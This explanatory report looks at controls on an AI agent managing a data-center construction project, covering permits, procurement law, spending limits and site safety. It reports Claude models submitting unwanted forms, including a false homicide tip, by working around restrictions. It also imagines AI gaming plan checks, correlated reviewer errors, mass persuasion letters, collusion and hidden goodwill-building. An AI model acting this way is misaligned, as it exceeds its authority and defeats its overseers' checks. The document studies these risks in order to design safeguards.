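The restricted account matters because AI agents have already filed things that nobody wanted. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models misbehaving on real websites, some of which belonged to federal, state or local agencies. In some incidents, the models submitted sensitive forms when they should not have. For instance, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, was told to invent and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages, and it sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that tests also led to 20 visa applications on a State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. The government had not processed any of them when the problem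 was discovered.

A list of prohibited actions can miss those its writer didn't anticipate. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions for the Haiku test prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit submitting forms.

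Anthropic's explanation for most of the incidents is more worrying for construction. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company's term, "persistence", for when Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Permit applications contain many such restrictions. If a form won't go through without an engineer's license number, a persistent AI manager might copy one from an old drawing.

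The authority may not notice a false submission. The false tip was marked as spam in the website's records, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them, almost 12 weeks later. But Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. These incidents came from tests and internal use, and a permit portal that requires a verified account would stop an agent without one.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's AI Model Triggers White House Crackdown After Filing 20 Visas* (2026) adds that the White House demanded incident reports and corrective action. An owner can limit access less strictly by letting the AI manager save drafts in the portal but allowing only an employee's account to submit them. Unlike an instruction,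 this restriction still works when the AI manager misunderstands it.

### AI at the building department

Authorities are adopting AI too. In July 2025, LA County launched a pilot of eCheck, a program from the Australian company Archistar, to speed up rebuilding after that year's wildfires (LA County, 2025). An applicant uploads drawings as PDFs, and the software checks them against the zoning and building rules and produces a clause-by-clause report, which the applicant attaches to the application. For a house that replaces a burned one, the software checks whether the new footprint is more than 10% larger than the old one. It can also check room sizes, windows, stairs and smoke alarms.

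LA County's AI plan-check software can't yet check most of what matters in a data center. According to the county's *Rebuilding Together* (2026), a January workshop presentation, the software didn't cover structural plans and calculations, energy documents, or mechanical, electrical and plumbing plans. The building department used it only for fire rebuilds, and human planners still reviewed the reports. In March the county was still running workshops on the tool, with human involvement on the agenda (LA County, *Rebuilding Together Using AI-Assisted Plan Check*, 2026). In the City of Los Angeles, the Mayor's Office made the beta version optional and expected early users to help train it.

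The measured results come from the vendor. Archistar's *AI Plan Review Platform* quotes a customer who saw a 54% reduction in plan processing time, and also quotes an estimate of roughly 50% time savings on zoning. In the county workshop, the company presented a future in which some cities issue permits instantly without human review. Currently, according to Gordon, writing for Archistar, each plan goes through three human reviews before a public planner sees it, and the report arrives in less than a week. The planning department may therefore save some of its time because the vendor's staff now do the work. The percentages also measure only speed, and a permit check can get faster by missing more violations.

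The federal tools are mostly for environmental review. *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (PNNL, 2026) describes a test by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and OpenAI in which AI coding agents drafted sections of environmental impact statements. Nineteen experts built 102 tasks from published statements by 19 agencies. The agents had to follow detailed instructions, extract facts from several documents and revise their own drafts. The researchers called the results promising but found that the agents still needed human oversight. In this test the AI writes on the government's behalf, so a weak draft could become the official account of a project's effects.

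Broadband Breakfast's *White House Pushes AI Tools To Speed Federal Permitting* (2026) reported in May that federal agencies were deploying AI and automated permitting systems. Katherine Scarlett, chair of the White House Council on Environmental Quality, told Bloomberg Law that software could also automate permit applications (*Trump's Environmental Adviser Sees Permitting Plans Taking Shape*). PNNL plans to offer search tools that would help companies prepare and submit their documents, so applicants and reviewers may soon use the same system.

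### When similar models write and review

An AI reviewer is less useful when it makes the same mistakes as the AI manager. If each overlooks a certain kind of code violation 10% of the time, both will miss it 1% of the time if their mistakes are independent and 10% of the time if their mistakes are identical.

Real models are somewhere in between. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated among ten language models that judge the quality of answers. The average correlation was 0.21, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical, so the ten judges provided only as much information as about 3.5 independent ones. In the permit example, a correlation of 0.21 would raise the share of violations that both systems miss from 1% to about 2.9%.

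Judging answers differs from checking drawings, so the true figure for permits could be higher or lower, and it may rise over time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that this wasn't mainly because all models get harder questions wrong. If the trend has continued into the current generation, buying the reviewer from a different developer would help less than it appears to.

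Giving applicants access to the review software creates a separate problem. In Los Angeles, applicants run the same check that the planner will later read, which helps homeowners catch honest mistakes early. But an AI manager could run such a check hundreds of times and keep whichever version of the plans passes. For example, if the software requires windows only in habitable rooms, relabeling a bedroom as storage would turn a failure into a pass. An experienced planner knows this trick and would question a house with four storage rooms.

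Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share. A building department could do this with old plans whose violations it already knows, then have people check for the kinds of violations that the AI systems tend to miss together. It could also keep part of its test private so applicants can't practice on it.

### Permits as an outside limit

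Permits limit an AI manager even when the owner's own controls fail. The owner can give the AI general authority over the whole $500 million, but can't issue a certificate of occupancy. The building department takes orders from neither of them, so its requirements still apply if the owner stops paying attention or wants the AI to cut corners. Public review also slows the work. Even if an AI could plan ten data centers in an afternoon, each would still need its own grid connection.

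But this protection depends on people with limited time. Suppose a building department can properly review 50 applications a week and AI managers double the number it receives to 100. If the reviewers keep their standards, the backlog grows by 50 a week, and after ten weeks a new applicant faces a ten-week wait. If they review all 100 each week, each application gets half the attention. This can happen without anyone intending it, because an AI manager can file a revised plan with little effort, while reading it takes the department hours. Fees that rise with each resubmission would help, as would a cap on open applications per site.

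Persuasion is a greater danger where officials have discretion. A fixed rule about stairway width leaves them little to weigh, but a zoning board deciding on an exception considers opinions, and an AI manager could write a different letter of support for every household within a mile. Federal agencies also receive public comments, and Construction Dive reports that the government's 2025 standards for permitting technology covered automated comment compilation. Officials could then be reading one AI system's summary of letters that another wrote. Requiring commenters to prove their identity would make it harder to invent residents, but comments from real residents whom the AI had misled would still get through.

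Physical inspections are probably the hardest part of the permit process to weaken, since an inspector who looks at the reinforcing steel before the concrete goes in doesn't have to trust the application. A department that saves time with AI plan checks could use some of it for more site visits.

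## Procurement contracts, change orders and payment

The fictional data center needs 300 commitments in addition to its 80 filings, and no public official checks the commitments. A building inspector can reject a weak beam but doesn't check whether the owner overpaid for it. For purchases, the owner has to rely mostly on its own controls over the AI manager, with some help from the lender.

### How an AI's order binds the owner

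When a builder's employee orders cement, the builder owes the money because agency law lets one person (the agent) make contracts for another (the principal). The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), taken from a summary of US agency law that courts often follow, describes two kinds of authority. An agent has *actual authority* when it reasonably believes, based on what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to act that way. It has *apparent authority* when something the principal said or did leads a third party to reasonably believe the agent is authorized.

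Actual authority covers more than explicit instructions. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine an assistant who has to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The boss doesn't say how, and the assistant picks a $150 courier over ones charging $100 and $75. The assistant probably had authority to do this, since a reasonable person could have made the same choice. If a site owner's only instruction is to have the site fenced by Monday, paying extra for weekend delivery is probably authorized too.

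Apparent authority is the bigger risk for an owner. Suppose the owner privately sets a $2 million limit on each order. The AI manager has been ordering from a company email address for months, and the owner has paid every invoice. The AI then orders $3 million of switchgear, the equipment that routes power and cuts it off in a fault. The supplier had no way to know about the limit, so the owner would probably have to honor the order. If the owner had told the supplier about the limit beforehand, the supplier couldn't reasonably have believed the AI was authorized to place the order.

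The risk continues after the owner dismisses the AI manager, because apparent authority lasts until suppliers have reason to know that the AI no longer acts for the owner. The owner should therefore notify suppliers in writing on the day of the dismissal.

Strictly speaking, an AI manager isn't a legal agent. In *A Warning on Agentic AI*, Mik (2026) reviews an article by Deborah DeMott, the law professor who drafted the American Law Institute's summary of agency law. DeMott regards an AI agent as a tool, because agency is a relationship between two persons and software isn't one. But she thinks courts could still use apparent authority to hold a company liable when it presents such a tool to outsiders. Mik doubts they need to. If the AI is a tool, its user is liable anyway, and people who deal with a company's software may not think of it as separate from the company. In a 2024 case, a tribunal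 treated Air Canada's chatbot as part of the airline's website and rejected its argument that it wasn't liable for a discount the chatbot had wrongly promised a customer.

The two views could lead to different results for the owner. Apparent authority protects only suppliers who reasonably believed the AI was authorized to place the order. If courts instead treat the AI's order as the owner's own, a limit the owner never disclosed may not protect the owner at all, even when the order was odd enough that a careful supplier would have asked questions.

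Legislation reaches a similar result without agency law. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a 1999 model statute that nearly every US state has adopted. Massachusetts's version of the key provision, the General Court's *Section 14*, lets two pieces of software form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The intention a contract normally requires comes from the person who set up and used the software. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes that UETA applies only if both sides have agreed to do business electronically.

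The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting is a newer model for national legislatures from the United Nations' trade law commission. It covers changes to a contract and its termination as well as the first order (UNCITRAL, 2025). If the parties have agreed on how to attribute automated messages, their procedure applies. Otherwise, a message is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefits. On the data center, these would normally point to the project company, which can't avoid attribution just because the result was unexpected.

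An optional article softens this. A supplier can't rely on an action that the owner couldn't reasonably have expected, if the supplier knew or should have known that the owner didn't expect it. If the AI manager ordered 240 generators for a building whose drawings show 24, a supplier with the drawings couldn't insist on the sale. If it ordered 30, the supplier might reasonably assume that the owner wanted spares. None of this binds anyone until a country enacts it, which the Commonwealth is trying to encourage, according to Slaw's article *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*.

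One reason to make the owner the party to the contract is that a supplier with an unpaid invoice needs to sue someone who has money, and software has none. Desai and Riedl point out that if principals could keep the good contracts and disown the bad ones, nobody could rely on agents. They also note that the threat of a lawsuit restrains a human agent but not software. Rasmusen (2001), in *Agency Law and Contract Formation*, applies the principle that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it with the least effort or expense. With an AI manager, that is usually the owner, who chose the AI and its limits, though a supplier can also call the owner to confirm a $12 million order before accepting it.

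Courts seem to be moving in this direction outside contract law too. According to PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026), a US appeals court held in September that when an AI agent enters a password-protected website, the person who directed it is responsible. The owner could try to recover its losses from the AI's vendor, and UNCITRAL's model law does not affect such claims. But Desai and Riedl expect vendors' terms of service to disclaim perfect operation, so an owner may have to pay for the unwanted switchgear and recover little.

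### How owners already divide authority

Owners already hire construction managers who either advise or guarantee a price. The table compares these two arrangements with two other common ones.

| Arrangement | Who signs with the builders | Who pays | Who bears overruns | Where an AI would fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction manager as adviser | The owner | The owner pays each contractor, plus the manager's fee | Mostly the owner, except on fixed-price work | In the manager's role |
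| Construction manager at risk | The manager | The owner pays the manager, who pays the subcontractors | The manager, above a guaranteed maximum price | Inside the manager's firm |
| Design-build | The owner signs with one firm, which hires subcontractors | The owner pays the firm | Mostly the firm, including for its own design mistakes | Inside the firm |
| Engineer under a FIDIC contract | The owner signs with a contractor | The owner pays what the Engineer certifies | Depends on which FIDIC contract they use | Preparing documents for a named person |

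Under the adviser arrangement, an AI manager could do most of its work without authority to sign contracts, but the owner has to sign many of them and bears most of the price risk.

An AI couldn't take over the role of a manager at risk by itself, because a price guarantee is worth only as much as the guarantor can pay. Suppose the guaranteed maximum is $150 million and the building costs $158 million. A construction firm with enough assets would cover the extra $8 million. If an AI vendor with $3 million in the bank gave the guarantee, the owner could have to pay the other $5 million. The vendor could buy a bond from an insurer, but the insurer would want a say in how the AI spends money. An owner who hires a human firm as manager at risk also signs far fewer contracts, which leaves less for the owner's AI to sign.

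In design-build, the same firm designs and builds the project. An AI inside that firm could change the design whenever a cheaper part became available, which might save a lot of time. But the owner has no independent designer to object if the cheaper part is worse, and would need to hire someone to check.

The last arrangement comes from FIDIC, the International Federation of Consulting Engineers, whose standard contracts are common on large international projects. The owner typically supplies the design under the Red Book, and the contractor does under the Yellow Book. The Silver Book puts most of the risk on the contractor. Aceris Law's *Construction Arbitration Handbook* (2026) compares how the three books allocate responsibility for design, site conditions, time and cost. FIDIC updated them in 2017, but the 1999 versions were still widely used in 2020, according to White & Case's *Introduction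 to the FIDIC Suite of Contracts* (2020).

Under the Red and Yellow Books, the owner appoints an Engineer to administer the contract, certify payments and order changes. The Engineer acts for the owner but can't amend the contract. Fenwick Elliott's *The Role of the Engineer in the FIDIC 2017 Editions* explains that the Engineer can be a firm, but a natural person must act for it and both sides must know who that person is. An AI therefore couldn't be the Engineer, though it could prepare the Engineer's documents.

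According to FIDIC (2023), an owner who wants to approve certain decisions must write this into the contract, and under most FIDIC books can't add such limits later without the contractor's agreement. Even with that clause in place, if the Engineer goes ahead without asking, the contract treats the owner as having approved, and the contractor can start work without investigating what the owner and the Engineer said to each other. So if an AI manager drafts a $1 million change and the Engineer issues it by mistake, the owner still has to pay. An owner who uses an AI manager therefore needs to check changes before the Engineer issues them.

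The Engineer also decides claims between the owner and the contractor. Howard Kennedy's *FIDIC 2017 Books* notes that the 2017 contracts require it to do so "neutrally" and without needing the owner's consent. BCLP's *FIDIC contracts human behaviours AI and carbon management* reports from an industry conference that contractors doubt someone paid by the owner can be neutral. They would have even more reason to doubt an AI that has spent two years cutting the owner's costs, so someone else should prepare the decisions on claims.

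### One purchase from start to finish

The data center's backup generators show where control matters in a single purchase. Suppose the 24 generators cost $12 million, so the purchase is one of the 40 large commitments that a human signs.

The purchase starts with a specification of how much power the generators must produce, how fast they must start and how loud they may be. The AI manager can draft it for an engineer. If the specification requires a feature that only one factory offers, that factory is effectively chosen before anyone bids, and the human who signs the order will see only one serious bid.

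Next, the AI manager invites bids and makes them comparable. Three suppliers offer $11.5 million, $12 million and $12.9 million. The lowest bid leaves out fuel tanks and delivery, which would add $900,000, so the $12 million bid is the cheapest. An AI can do this kind of comparison quickly and well, but the owner should check what it added to each bid and why.

A person then signs the contract. The supplier wants a 20% deposit of $2.4 million to reserve a place on the factory's long waiting list. The owner receives nothing in return for many months. If the supplier goes bankrupt in that time, the owner may lose the deposit unless a bank has guaranteed its return. An AI manager that compares only prices could recommend a supplier that refuses to provide such a guarantee.

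When the generators arrive, someone has to count them and check that they match the order. The owner's representative then certifies that the supplier has earned the next payment of $8.4 million. The owner holds back the last 10%, or $1.2 million, as *retainage* until the generators have been installed and have passed their tests. This gives the supplier a reason to come back and fix a generator that won't start.

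An AI manager could handle the paperwork for procurement contracts, change orders and payment, but letting it control several steps at once is dangerous. Accounts departments normally pay an invoice only if it matches both the order and a delivery record, and different people create each document. If one AI can write the order, record the delivery and approve the invoice, all three can match even if the goods never reached the site. A person or an independent inspector should record the delivery, and the AI manager shouldn't be able to edit that record.

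The owner also needs separate control over payments. A limit on orders wouldn't prevent an early release of the retainage, which creates no new commitment but would deprive the owner of $1.2 million of leverage over the supplier. The owner can't rely much on regulation. International Business Times' *AI Agents Are Buying Things Online* (2026) reported in August that a 40-member industry body governed the standard AI agents use to spend money and that the federal government had issued no rules of its own.

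### Why change orders matter as much as the first contract

A change order, which FIDIC calls a variation, alters the work, the price or the completion date after the parties have signed the contract. Development Asia's *Contract Management under FIDIC 2017 Red Book* lists common causes such as new regulations, an owner's change of mind, site conditions and mistakes in the original documents. A project of this size will have many change orders.

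Contractors usually compete for the first contract but not for change orders. Suppose the owner has to move an electrical room. The contractor on site asks for $600,000. A rival would do it for $400,000 but needs three weeks to get started, and each week of delay costs the owner $1 million. The owner will pay the $600,000. A contractor who expects many changes may bid low to win the job and plan to make its profit on the change orders.

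Change orders can also add up to more than most contracts. If they add 8% to a $150 million building contract, they total $12 million, as much as all the generators cost. An AI manager that had to ask before signing a $12 million order but could approve changes of up to $2 million on its own could commit the same amount by approving six changes.

A change can cost the owner far more than its price. If each week of delay costs $1 million, a $50,000 change that delays completion by three weeks costs $3.05 million. Accepting a less reliable cooling pump or waiving the damages a contractor owes for finishing late might not change the contract price at all. The owner should therefore set separate limits on added time and on changes to quality. The owner should also count each change toward the total price of its contract. If the AI manager signs a $1.9 million earthworks contract and later wants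 to add $300,000, the total would pass the $2 million limit and a person would have to approve the change.

Someone also has to work out whether the owner owes anything for a change, because the contractor may already have agreed to bear that risk. The answer depends on clauses that can be scattered over hundreds of pages. Ersoz and colleagues judged contracts to be among the hardest project documents for software to use, rating them low on how easily a program can retrieve a specific item and how explicitly they encode their meaning. The strongest current models probably cope better than this suggests, but on a disputed $2 million change the owner should still pay a lawyer to read the contract. Changes can also begin without a document, when someone tells a crew to do the work differently.

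### Two spending limits

The simplest control is a *per-order limit*, the largest single commitment the AI manager may make without human approval. Humans sign the data center's 40 largest commitments, which total $425 million. Suppose the AI manager may sign the other 260 by itself, with a limit of $2 million each. The owner expects these to total $75 million. But if every order reached the limit, the total would be

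260 × $2 million = $520 million,

which is more than the project's whole budget, before counting the $425 million that humans signed. This is the worst case, and a normal project would come nowhere near it. But each supplier would see only one ordinary-looking order from a company that pays its bills, so each could have a good claim to its money. Nothing in a per-order limit stops the AI manager from placing more than 260 orders, or from splitting a $10 million purchase into five.

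An *aggregate limit*, the largest total the AI may commit between two human reviews, fixes most of this. Set at $10 million, it caps the owner's unreviewed exposure at

$10 million ÷ $500 million = 2% of the budget,

however many orders the AI manager places. The planned $75 million then needs at least eight reviews, since 75 ÷ 10 = 7.5, including one for the last batch. If change orders add $12 million to what the AI signs, the total is $87 million and the minimum rises to nine.

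At half an hour per order, reading all 260 takes 130 hours, or about 16 hours for each of eight reviews. A tighter limit barely changes the total reading time, because people read the same orders in smaller batches. With a $5 million limit, the owner would need at least 15 reviews, but each would take about nine hours and exposure would fall to 1% of the budget.

The main drawback of a tight limit is that work may stop while the AI manager waits for a review. The owner can avoid most of this by starting each review early. If people start reading when unreviewed orders reach $6 million, the AI manager can commit another $4 million while they work without exposure exceeding $10 million. This takes about 13 reviews of 20 orders each. It only works if the reviewers can refuse to reset the count, because if someone resets it without reading the orders, the limit is effectively $75 million.

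The owner could add a budget for each type of purchase, so that the AI manager can't spend $10 million on fencing.

As with permit filings, an instruction to the AI manager isn't enough to enforce the limit. Ersoz and colleagues describe a safer design for database queries, in which the model proposes a query and ordinary software controls what runs. Purchasing can work the same way, with a program that adds up the orders and blocks any that would push the total over the limit. Desai and Riedl argue that such software interfaces can restrict an AI agent more firmly than the law restricts a human, who can disobey and hope not to get caught.

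However, the purchasing program can't stop an AI manager from emailing an order directly to a supplier. The owner should tell suppliers in writing that an order counts only if it carries a number from the purchasing system. Then a supplier that accepts an order without a number can't easily claim it reasonably believed the AI was authorized. Suppliers should be willing to agree, because checking a number takes a minute and also protects them from forged orders.

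### What spending limits miss

A limit on new spending doesn't stop the AI manager from canceling an order, because canceling commits no new money. But if it cancels the generators, the owner may lose the $2.4 million deposit and its place in the factory's queue. If replacements arrive 20 weeks later and hold up the opening, the delay costs another $20 million. The AI manager should therefore need the same approval to cancel an order as to place it.

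Small purchases can also commit the owner to larger ones. Suppose the AI manager spends $400,000 on a control system that works only with one manufacturer's cooling equipment. The owner then has to buy $6 million of equipment from that manufacturer, and will probably depend on it for spare parts as long as the building runs. Neither order looks wrong on its own, and a human may even sign the $6 million order, since by then there is no alternative. Before approving any purchase that restricts later choices, the owner should compare the options' costs over the building's life, including maintenance and switching.

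The owner can even take on obligations because the AI manager did nothing. Fenwick Elliott notes that FIDIC's 2017 contracts set time limits for responses and attach consequences to missing them. If a contractor submits a new schedule and nobody objects in time, the owner may be bound by it. Agency law also usually treats a principal as knowing important facts that its agent knows. DeMott warns that if courts applied this rule to AI, a company could be treated as knowing everything its AI system had processed. Mik is skeptical, because it is hard to establish what a neural network "knows". But a supplier that emailed the AI manager about a defect would argue that it had told the owner. Formal notices should go to a person as well as to the AI.

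Favors are harder to control because they may leave no record. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent may not use its position to take a material benefit from a third party, such as a vacation paid for by a supplier. With an AI manager, the supplier could instead promise to buy software from the AI's vendor. Or the AI could give one electrical firm most of the small orders and later ask it for priority over other customers. That might help the project, but it would also build goodwill that the AI could use for other goals, a form of power that doesn't appear in the accounts. Desai and Riedl found that the duty of loyalty has no counterpart in the standard computer science account of agents, and they want developers to include it when they train AI systems. Until that works reliably, the owner can record all the AI's contact with suppliers and check whether one firm keeps winning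 orders without making the best offer.

PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) raises the possibility that purchasing agents working for different buyers could agree to cap what they pay suppliers. A spending limit would not catch this, because the AI manager would be spending less than planned. The owner might not find out until there is an antitrust investigation.

Finally, human approval can take too long. Suppose the generator factory has a free production slot and holds its offer until Friday, but the person who can sign is away until Monday. If the next slot is ten weeks later, the delay could cost the owner $10 million, nearly the price of the generators. This is the best argument for letting the AI manager sign large orders, but the owner can also prevent the delay by giving a second person authority to sign and by approving the purchase in advance within set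 conditions. For example, the owner could let the AI manager accept an offer from any of three named suppliers, for up to $12.5 million, with a bank guarantee for the deposit and delivery by October. The AI could then accept a suitable offer within minutes, but would still have to ask for approval if the best offer were $12.6 million.

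## Directing workers and machines on the site

Earthworks are the digging and leveling that come before the foundations. After the data center's earthworks contract is signed, someone still has to decide where the excavators start, which way the trucks turn and how to keep the sides of the hole from collapsing. Construction lawyers call these decisions *means and methods*. Building contracts normally leave them to the contractor, while the owner specifies the result, such as a level pad of firm soil at a certain height.

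### Specifying a result or a method

An owner can specify a result, such as "compact the soil to 95% of its maximum density," or a method, such as "make eight passes with a 12-ton roller." If the owner specified the method and the soil is still soft after eight passes, the contractor has done what the owner asked and will want more money to compact it again.

The American Institute of Architects' *AIA Document A201™* (2017) is a common US form for building contracts. Section 3.3.1, as reproduced by Law Insider, makes the contractor "solely responsible for" the methods and sequence of construction and gives it control over them. It makes sense to keep responsibility and control together, because a firm that can choose how to dig can also choose a safer way.

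Few owners have had the staff to plan a contractor's digging in detail, so many never tried. An AI manager could do it for almost nothing. It might work out that starting at the north end would save four days, then send the new sequence straight to the foremen. The owner would then have chosen the contractor's digging method, even if the new sequence is better.

When the contract documents specify a method, the 2017 form still makes the contractor responsible for its safety. A contractor who thinks the method may be unsafe has to notify the owner and the architect and propose an alternative, which the architect checks only against the design. National Law Review's *Part 3* describes this as a new duty to evaluate a process that someone else chose. McCormick Barstow (2018), a law firm, adds that the revised clause neither allows nor requires the contractor to stop work over such a concern.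 The firm also says that AGC, a contractors' association, has advised its members to negotiate changes to the clause.

That clause covers instructions in the contract documents. A message from the AI manager to a foreman usually isn't part of those documents, so it may be unclear who is responsible for a method the message specifies. If the AI manager makes 200 schedule changes a day, a contractor could also spend much of the day working out which are instructions. The contract could settle this by treating anything the AI sends to the site as a suggestion until the contractor's superintendent adopts it.

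### Control by contract or in practice

Safety law looks past the contract. The US workplace safety agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), can penalize several employers for one hazard. OSHA's *Multi-Employer Citation Policy* (1999) distinguishes four roles, and a firm can have more than one of them:

- A creating employer caused the hazard.
- An exposing employer has its own employees in danger.
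- A correcting employer has the job of fixing that kind of hazard, such as a carpentry firm that maintains the guardrails.
- A controlling employer has general supervisory authority over the site, including the power to correct safety violations or make others correct them.

A firm can become a controlling employer through its contract or through what it does in practice. In one of OSHA's examples, a construction manager's contract denies it any right to enforce safety rules but requires it to set the schedule and sequence of work, settle disputes between subcontractors and make purchases that affect safety. A subcontractor asks to start later, after another firm has installed guardrails. OSHA treats the manager as a controlling employer despite the disclaimer, because the manager's answer determines whether the crew works next to an unprotected drop. If the manager refuses, OSHA can cite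 it for the fall hazard.

In a second example, a firm's only duties are to report to the owner on how well subcontractors are complying and to make the contract payments. It isn't a controlling employer, even when its reports cover safety. In a third, a manager has no broad formal authority but controls most of the subcontractors' work, and OSHA counts it as a controlling employer.

An AI manager can't be an employer, so OSHA would probably look at the project company or at the firm that operates the AI. The owner resembles the firm in the second example if the AI only reports on progress, but resembles the manager in the first if the AI sets the sequence of work and settles conflicts between trades. An owner could drift from the second position to the first without noticing. Suppose the AI begins by recommending a sequence each week. After six months of good recommendations, the foremen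 follow them without asking anyone, although the contract still describes the AI as advisory. The AI then has real authority over the site, and the owner may have a controlling employer's duties.

A controlling employer has lighter duties toward other firms' workers than toward its own. It must take reasonable care, and how often it must inspect depends on the size of the project, the pace of the work, how often the hazards change and the other firm's safety record. An AI manager that rearranges the work every few hours would change the hazards more often, so the owner would probably need to inspect more often, which would use up some of the time the AI saved.

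Cameras could make the owner's legal position worse. OSHA describes a general contractor who repeatedly found a painting firm working without fall protection and pointed it out each time, but did nothing more. OSHA considers a citation appropriate because the contractor had no system of escalating penalties. An AI manager that watches every floor might log 40 missing guardrails in a week. If it only emails the subcontractor about each one, the owner will have a record of hazards it knew about and left in place.

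It's hard to know in advance how OSHA would classify a particular arrangement. When a lawyer asked about three hypothetical cases involving fall hazards, OSHA (2017) refused to classify them because it decides on the facts of each site. States with their own safety programs also didn't have to adopt the federal policy. If an owner kept the AI manager's title vague to avoid these duties, a system would be directing dangerous work with nobody clearly responsible for safety. It would be better for the owner to choose one human firm to control the site, normally the general contractor, and send the AI manager's proposals through that firm's superintendent.

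### What human crews can catch

When an AI manager directs people, each instruction has to go through someone who can object to it. Under OSHA's policy, a subcontractor whose workers face a hazard it can't fix must warn them, protect them in some other way and ask the responsible firm to fix the hazard. In extreme cases, such as imminent danger, it must take the workers off the job.

In an example from OSHA, an electrical subcontractor's workers used a ramp beside exposed steel bars that could impale someone who fell. The subcontractor asked the general contractor several times to cover the bars and meanwhile sent its workers by another route, so OSHA would not cite it. But OSHA would cite a cleaning firm that asked for guardrails around a hole, was refused, and then let its workers carry on without harnesses. So a subcontractor can't defend itself by saying that the AI manager told it to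 go ahead.

Individual workers can also question a foreman, complain to OSHA and, in limited circumstances, refuse work that could kill them. They know things about the site that may never reach the AI manager's records. For example, an operator may remember that a crew buried a cable last month where today's plan shows a trench.

Workers' objections work best as a check on dangers they can see from where they stand. An excavator operator would question an order to dig under an occupied trailer, but cannot tell whether the owner approved a second substation. An AI manager that splits the work into small tasks could also leave each worker seeing too little of the plan to know when to object. Workers also object less when they depend on the system for their next shift. AI agents can already hire people directly, as one did for a gym, and some accounts of AI-driven industrial growth begin with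 AI systems directing human labor. If the AI manager assigns the shifts, a person should decide on dismissals, and every worker should have the phone number of someone at the general contractor who can overrule it.

### Construction robots in 2026

Some of these objections don't apply when robots do the work. Thibault (2026), in *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites*, reported in August that small machines doing repetitive tasks had been the most successful so far, but that this was starting to change. The clearest example of the change is Bedrock Robotics, a San Francisco company that former engineers at Waymo, the self-driving car firm, founded in 2024. It adds sensors and a computer to ordinary excavators.

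Bedrock's best-documented work took place under human supervision, on a 130-acre factory site in the US Southwest. ENR's *Bedrock Robotics Excavators Remove 65,000 Cubic Yards of Dirt on Southwest Project* reports that its excavators loaded more than 65,000 cubic yards (about 50,000 cubic meters) of earth and rock into trucks with human drivers. The contractor, Sundt Construction, planned to move about 700,000 cubic yards, so this was about 9% of the job. Sundt's project manager put Bedrock's share of equipment use at about 10%. He told Robotics & Automation News (2025) that his best operators aren't interested in monotonous mass excavation, which makes loading trucks a sensible task to automate first.

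In August 2026, Bedrock announced that it had deployed excavators with nobody in the cab at three sites. Oitzman (2026), in *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off*, describes the work as clearing, rough cuts and preparation for foundations. The large figures in the announcement are for the projects as a whole, and The Rundown's *Bedrock’s autonomous excavators target construction’s operator shortage* points out that Bedrock hasn't established how much of the earth on those projects its machines have moved.

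| Project | Operator in the cab or supervising | Size of the whole project | Amount Bedrock's machines moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory site in the Southwest, with Sundt | Yes | About 700,000 cubic yards | More than 65,000 cubic yards |
| Water treatment plant in Nevada, with Sundt | No | Not stated | Not stated |
| Earthworks in Texas, with Champion Site Prep | No | Several million cubic yards | Not stated |
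| Sitework with Zachry Construction | No | 1.2 million cubic yards | Not stated |

Dina (2026) reports in *Bedrock Robotics raises $600M at a $4.1bn valuation for robot diggers* that customers have paid for operator-free digging since mid-August, and that one new customer plans to test trenching, which takes more precision. Bedrock told reporters that its first machines are approaching human productivity and rarely need remote help. No one outside the company has confirmed either claim yet, and a fair comparison with human productivity would also have to count the people who maintain and supervise the machines.

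People still decide what Bedrock Robotics' autonomous excavators dig. According to Construction Dive, a site manager sets the initial plan, and the excavator works out its own movements. It runs only in conditions that Bedrock has approved and stops if it detects a fault or someone gets too close. When it gets stuck, it contacts Bedrock's staff. Crews also organize access and vehicle movements around it, according to Move the Needle's *Bedrock Robotics raises $600 million as autonomous excavators enter paid service* (2026).

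Bedrock wants to automate more of this. BD+C's *Fully automated excavators deployed on construction jobsites* quotes its aim of "fleets that can self-orchestrate across machine types", with excavators, bulldozers and trucks dividing up a job. CapitalG, one of its investors, imagines a contractor asking for a site ready for foundations and letting the system organize the machines. This would resemble an ordinary contract for a result, except that software would choose the means and methods. In August, Bedrock's technology chief still described coordinated machines as "coming soon".

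Monumental, a company in Amsterdam, uses small electric robots to lay bricks and sells the finished work. Contractors hire it like any specialist subcontractor, at a price per brick or per square meter, so an AI manager could order a wall without sending commands to the robots. Lazarus (2026), in *He sold his last company to Palantir*, reports that Monumental has more than 150 robots on European sites and quotes its founder as saying "We're selling them a wall". Monumental uses the bricks and mortar that the contractor has already specified, so regulators have no new material to approve. A rival Australian machine can lay up to 360 blocks an hour but costs nearly $6 million, which a contractor would have to spend before knowing whether it works.

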